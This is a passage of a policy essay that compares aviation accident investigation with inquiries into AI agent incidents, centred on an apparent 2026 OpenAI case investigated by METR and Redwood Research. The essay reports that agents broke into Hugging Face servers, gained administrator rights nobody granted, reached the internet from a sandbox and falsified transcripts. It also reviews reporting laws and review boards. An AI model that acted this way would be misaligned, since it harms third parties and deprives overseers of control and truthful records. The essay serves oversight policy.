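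Boeing tested those rules in June 2024, when one of its executives gave journalists unpublished details of the panel investigation and speculated about the cause. The NTSB stopped sharing information from the investigation with the company and said it would subpoena any records it needed. Boeing could not end the investigation in response.

The Board's weakness is that it can only recommend changes. It asked for 25-hour cockpit voice recorders in October 2018, after the San Francisco near miss. The FAA issued a rule more than seven years later, after Congress had ordered it to.

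### Seven questions and six days

On 29 July 2026, eight days after disclosing the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reached its agreement with METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. The first visit began that evening and lasted two days. OpenAI invited the three investigators back for two-day visits on 5 and 15 August.

The agreement set seven questions: which models took part and what OpenAI used them for; what instructions the agents had; what they did, and in what order; how they reasoned; whether they tried to hide their actions; how much they worked together; and whether the design of ExploitGym, the evaluation they were taking, contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question, which is fair because many of the tasks were impossible, but the answer could also ease pressure on the company.

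The day before, METR had described what such an investigation could cover. Three of those topics are missing from the list: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The two sides also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had gone, and how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were.

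An airline equivalent would be an inquiry that could examine how the pilots flew but not how the airline had trained them. In the Alaska Airlines case, the NTSB went further and concluded that Boeing had not given its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also criticised the FAA's supervision of Boeing.

| Term | NTSB and the Alaska Airlines panel | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI |
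|---|---|---|
| Consent | The law required an investigation whatever the companies wanted. | OpenAI chose to allow one. |
| Time | About 17 months | Six days on site, with a report four weeks after the agreement |
| Questions | The Board chose them. | Seven, agreed in advance |
| Period | As far back as the cause led, including factory work in September 2023 | 26 June to 13 July, set by OpenAI |
| Access | Custody of the recorders, entry, inspection and subpoenas | The investigators could ask for data but could not collect it from OpenAI's systems. |
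| Publication | The Board decides what to publish, within legal limits on trade secrets. | OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the broad scope and terms. |
| Money | Congress pays. | No fee, but about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models |

The investigators also couldn't question the internal model that ran most of the attacking agents, because OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

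Wijk and colleagues nevertheless call the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI gave them more data when they pointed out gaps, and nine of its researchers talked to them in some depth during a busy period. They also state that OpenAI made no redactions important to their conclusions other than those noted in the report.

Critics replied that a report isn't independent if its subject can redact it, however honest its writers are. They asked why the inquiry stopped on 13 July, even though agents later attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. They also pointed out that the investigators will need OpenAI's goodwill to get access to the next incident.

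Wijk and colleagues concede part of this. They write that METR's work relies on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigations. This concern affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

The report is so damaging that OpenAI plainly did not dictate it. It describes falsified transcripts and hundreds of agents knowingly attacking another company. The terms did more to limit what the investigators could ask than what they could write. An airline would expect the NTSB to ask on the first day why the on-call staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June and why news of the message board's discovery never reached the leaders who needed to know, but nobody outside OpenAI has examined either question with comparable access.

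METR's agreement with Anthropic, announced in September, is broader. It runs for eight weeks at first and covers all four intrusions. METR may read transcripts from outside the periods when the intrusions happened, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. Without that permission, an employee who answered a question frankly might be breaking a contract. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but both must agree to any extension. METR had not yet reported when Anthropic published its own diagnosis.

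### Below the threshold

The law required little of this. California officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organisation GovAI.

The wording of the state's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, helps explain why. Most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or harm from a "catastrophic risk", defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The agents at OpenAI broke into another company's servers and copied private code, but nobody was hurt.

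Aviation law sets a much lower threshold for reporting, since an airline must report even a harmless landing on a taxiway. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which compares nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries, likewise treats an event that could have caused harm as an incident. It also notes that there was no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

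OpenAI notified the European authorities. But according to GovAI, EU law does not require an independent investigation after an incident or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. The AI Act does let the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself and appoint independent experts to help, so the Commission could choose to hold an inquiry.

GovAI makes seven recommendations to lawmakers:

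1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of attributing an agent's actions.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
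7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

Covering evaluations would have most changed what the public learned in 2026, because the break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic began during evaluations. For the Hugging Face inquiry, independent investigation would have mattered most, because OpenAI could not have set the inquiry's dates or ruled out questions about its own response.

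Near misses are harder to legislate for. A company whose detectors raise mostly false alarms could send investigators more reports than they can review, or decide that nothing it saw had come close to causing harm. Aviation rules avoid some of this by naming particular events that must be reported, such as the taxiway landing. A list for AI might start with two events that happened at OpenAI before the attack: an agent gaining administrator rights that nobody gave it, and an agent reaching the internet from a sandbox that should have been sealed.

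### A reporting channel in Washington

Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the White House has begun to build a reporting process to back up its demand for prompt reports. At its first formal meeting, in October, the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, asked Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a way for AI companies to tell federal officials about breaches, hacks and other incidents.

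The next day the National Institute of Standards and Technology published voluntary practices with the National Security Agency and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The practices define a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, and those actions compromise the rules or safeguards its operator uses to limit the task or keep people in charge. An incident can count even if it harms nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

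By that definition, OpenAI had a control incident weeks before any agent touched Hugging Face. Under the practices, a company should also preserve evidence, reconstruct what its agents did, find the root cause and strengthen its controls before restarting. If OpenAI had followed them after the package store went down on 4 July, it would have had to work out what the agents were using the store for before it resumed testing three days later.

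The definition of a control incident leaves out many ordinary business failures. The furniture shop's agent had permission to issue refunds and bypassed no safeguards, so its $240 mistake doesn't count. Neither does an attack like the one on Microsoft 365 Copilot, because the practices exclude cases caused mainly by instructions an outsider planted. This narrow scope is reasonable in a document about keeping control of advanced models, but it gives a small deployer nowhere to take an unexplained failure.

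These practices leave the company to investigate itself. Reports from many companies may show officials a pattern, and Hoefer is right that this would be valuable. But receiving reports does not give a government office the power to demand the transcripts. Michael's department also buys AI systems, so it lacks the distance from the industry that Congress wanted for the NTSB.

Congress has several proposals before it but has passed none. In July Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* to improve how the government tracks AI security and safety incidents. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, including one that would require incident reports and outside audits from developers of advanced AI. None had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

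The proposal closest to an accident board is a bill that followed a series of technology outages. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on it on 18 November in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*. The bill has very little time, because if it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Others want a new agency. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported that experts called in September for a federal body to investigate AI breakouts, warning that "luck is no substitute for the law". The next House may be more receptive. Johnson's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026) reported in December that Democrats plan to investigate AI companies and want new security rules, while Republicans complain that the government isn't enforcing existing laws. A congressional committee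 can issue subpoenas and embarrass a company in public, but its members change every two years and have to campaign for re-election.

### A board that one memo closed

The United States has already tried an accident board for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) grew out of an executive order by President Biden and began work in February 2022. Its members, government officials and security experts from private companies, reviewed major cyber incidents and recommended improvements. *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) describes it as loosely modelled on the NTSB.

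The board resembled the NTSB only loosely. Its members had other jobs and received no pay for serving, as Corporate Compliance Insights noted. CISA supported and funded it, according to MeriTalk, so the board had no budget or staff of its own. It also could not issue subpoenas. The comparison with the NTSB came up again at a hearing on the board that the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs held in January 2024.

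Even so, the CSRB showed that a voluntary process can produce harsh findings about a powerful company. In 2023 hackers linked to China got into the email accounts of senior US officials through Microsoft's systems, and Microsoft cooperated with the board's review. In its 2024 report, the board called the intrusion preventable and the company's security culture inadequate. It helped that the victims included the US government, one of Microsoft's largest customers, whereas Hugging Face has no such leverage over OpenAI.

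The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which housed the Cyber Safety Review Board, drafted a bill to establish it in law (DHS, 2023), but Congress did not pass one. On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, DHS dismissed every member in a short memo. It cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) reports that the department dismissed its AI Safety and Security Board at the same time.

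The CSRB was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies, as SecureWorld points out. Four Democratic senators later asked the department to revive the board.

A statute does not fully protect an investigative board. In May 2025 President Trump also dismissed Alvin Brown, a member of the NTSB. But the NTSB kept investigating accidents because Congress had given it permanent duties, money and several hundred staff. An AI review board would need the same for its longer inquiries to survive a change of president.

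### Money, experts and secrets

Cost is a weak objection to a body that investigates harm by AI agents, provided it can choose its cases. The NTSB costs taxpayers roughly $140 million a year, slightly less than the 2026 budget for the stock market's Consolidated Audit Trail. Its staff of about 400 cover railways, ships, roads and pipelines as well as aircraft. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of computing on one very large incident, so $140 million would pay the computing bill for 350 inquiries of that size, before salaries. Cost would become a problem if the body tried to investigate every small error, such as a mistaken refund. The NTSB doesn't send a team to every light aircraft that slides off a runway either, and often relies on FAA staff to gather the facts.

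Experts are harder to find than funding. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, according to The Decoder, and it also works with American, British and European authorities. In May 2026 it published a study of the companies' internal agents that documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. If a government investigated OpenAI now, both the government and OpenAI would probably turn to METR for help.

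Aviation has the same shortage and deals with it by borrowing the manufacturer's engineers under strict rules. A body investigating AI incidents could likewise make OpenAI's researchers a party to an inquiry, while its own staff controlled the questions and the analysis. The UK's AI Security Institute shows that a government can hire people able to do this work. It is not yet a model of independence, because the incident it reconstructed happened in its own tests.

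Companies also have secrets worth protecting, such as how they train a model or how an agent got through a security hole that others haven't closed. Protecting those secrets justifies keeping some findings out of a published report, but it doesn't justify letting the company choose which ones. The NTSB routinely reads trade secrets, and the law limits when it may release them. A similar body could have asked a court to make OpenAI decrypt its internal model and run it under supervision, then published the results without describing how the model worked.

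### When the same report could lose a lawsuit

The hardest problem is getting people to be candid. A useful incident report explains what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, but Hoefer points out that the same facts could be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. State officials had earlier said the attack was too minor to require a report. These positions are legally consistent because the reporting threshold and the lawsuit rest on different tests. But another company's lawyers could easily conclude that it is safest to report only what the statute requires and not invite outside investigators.

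Aviation law separates facts from investigators' conclusions. If AI law did the same, California could still obtain OpenAI's transcripts and the emails of its on-call staff, but it could not present the investigators' view of the cause to a jury. No statute gives METR's report that protection.

That bargain would hurt an injured person more than it hurts the family of an air passenger. An expert can study an aircraft's recorder data in days or weeks, but someone suing over the Hugging Face attack would have more text than anyone could read. If the official analysis couldn't be used in court, a small company might be unable to afford its own. A fairer rule would let courts see the investigators' reconstructed timeline and their index of the transcripts, and exclude only their judgement of why the incident happened.

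GovAI's safe harbour would protect companies at an earlier stage, when they decide whether to report at all. But a careless company could gain immunity by confessing promptly. NASA's scheme for pilots limits this risk by excluding crimes and accidents, and an AI version could also exclude companies that had ignored earlier warnings.

Companies also fear being held to a first account that turns out to be wrong, as Anthropic's July explanation of its intrusions largely did. According to Rep. Moran's office, the AI Incident Reporting Act would let developers file an initial report in good faith and add to it as they learn more. The bill would also protect sensitive and classified information.

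An investigator with all these powers could still tell the public nothing. Annex 13 asks governments to publish a final report within 12 months of an accident if they can. Yet IATA, the airlines' trade association, found published reports for fewer than six in ten of the accidents between 2018 and 2023. Some countries lack trained investigators, and some are reluctant to publicly criticize a state-owned airline. When an inquiry runs past a year, the annex also requires a public progress statement on each anniversary of the accident. Congress could require the same statements from an AI investigator at almost no cost.
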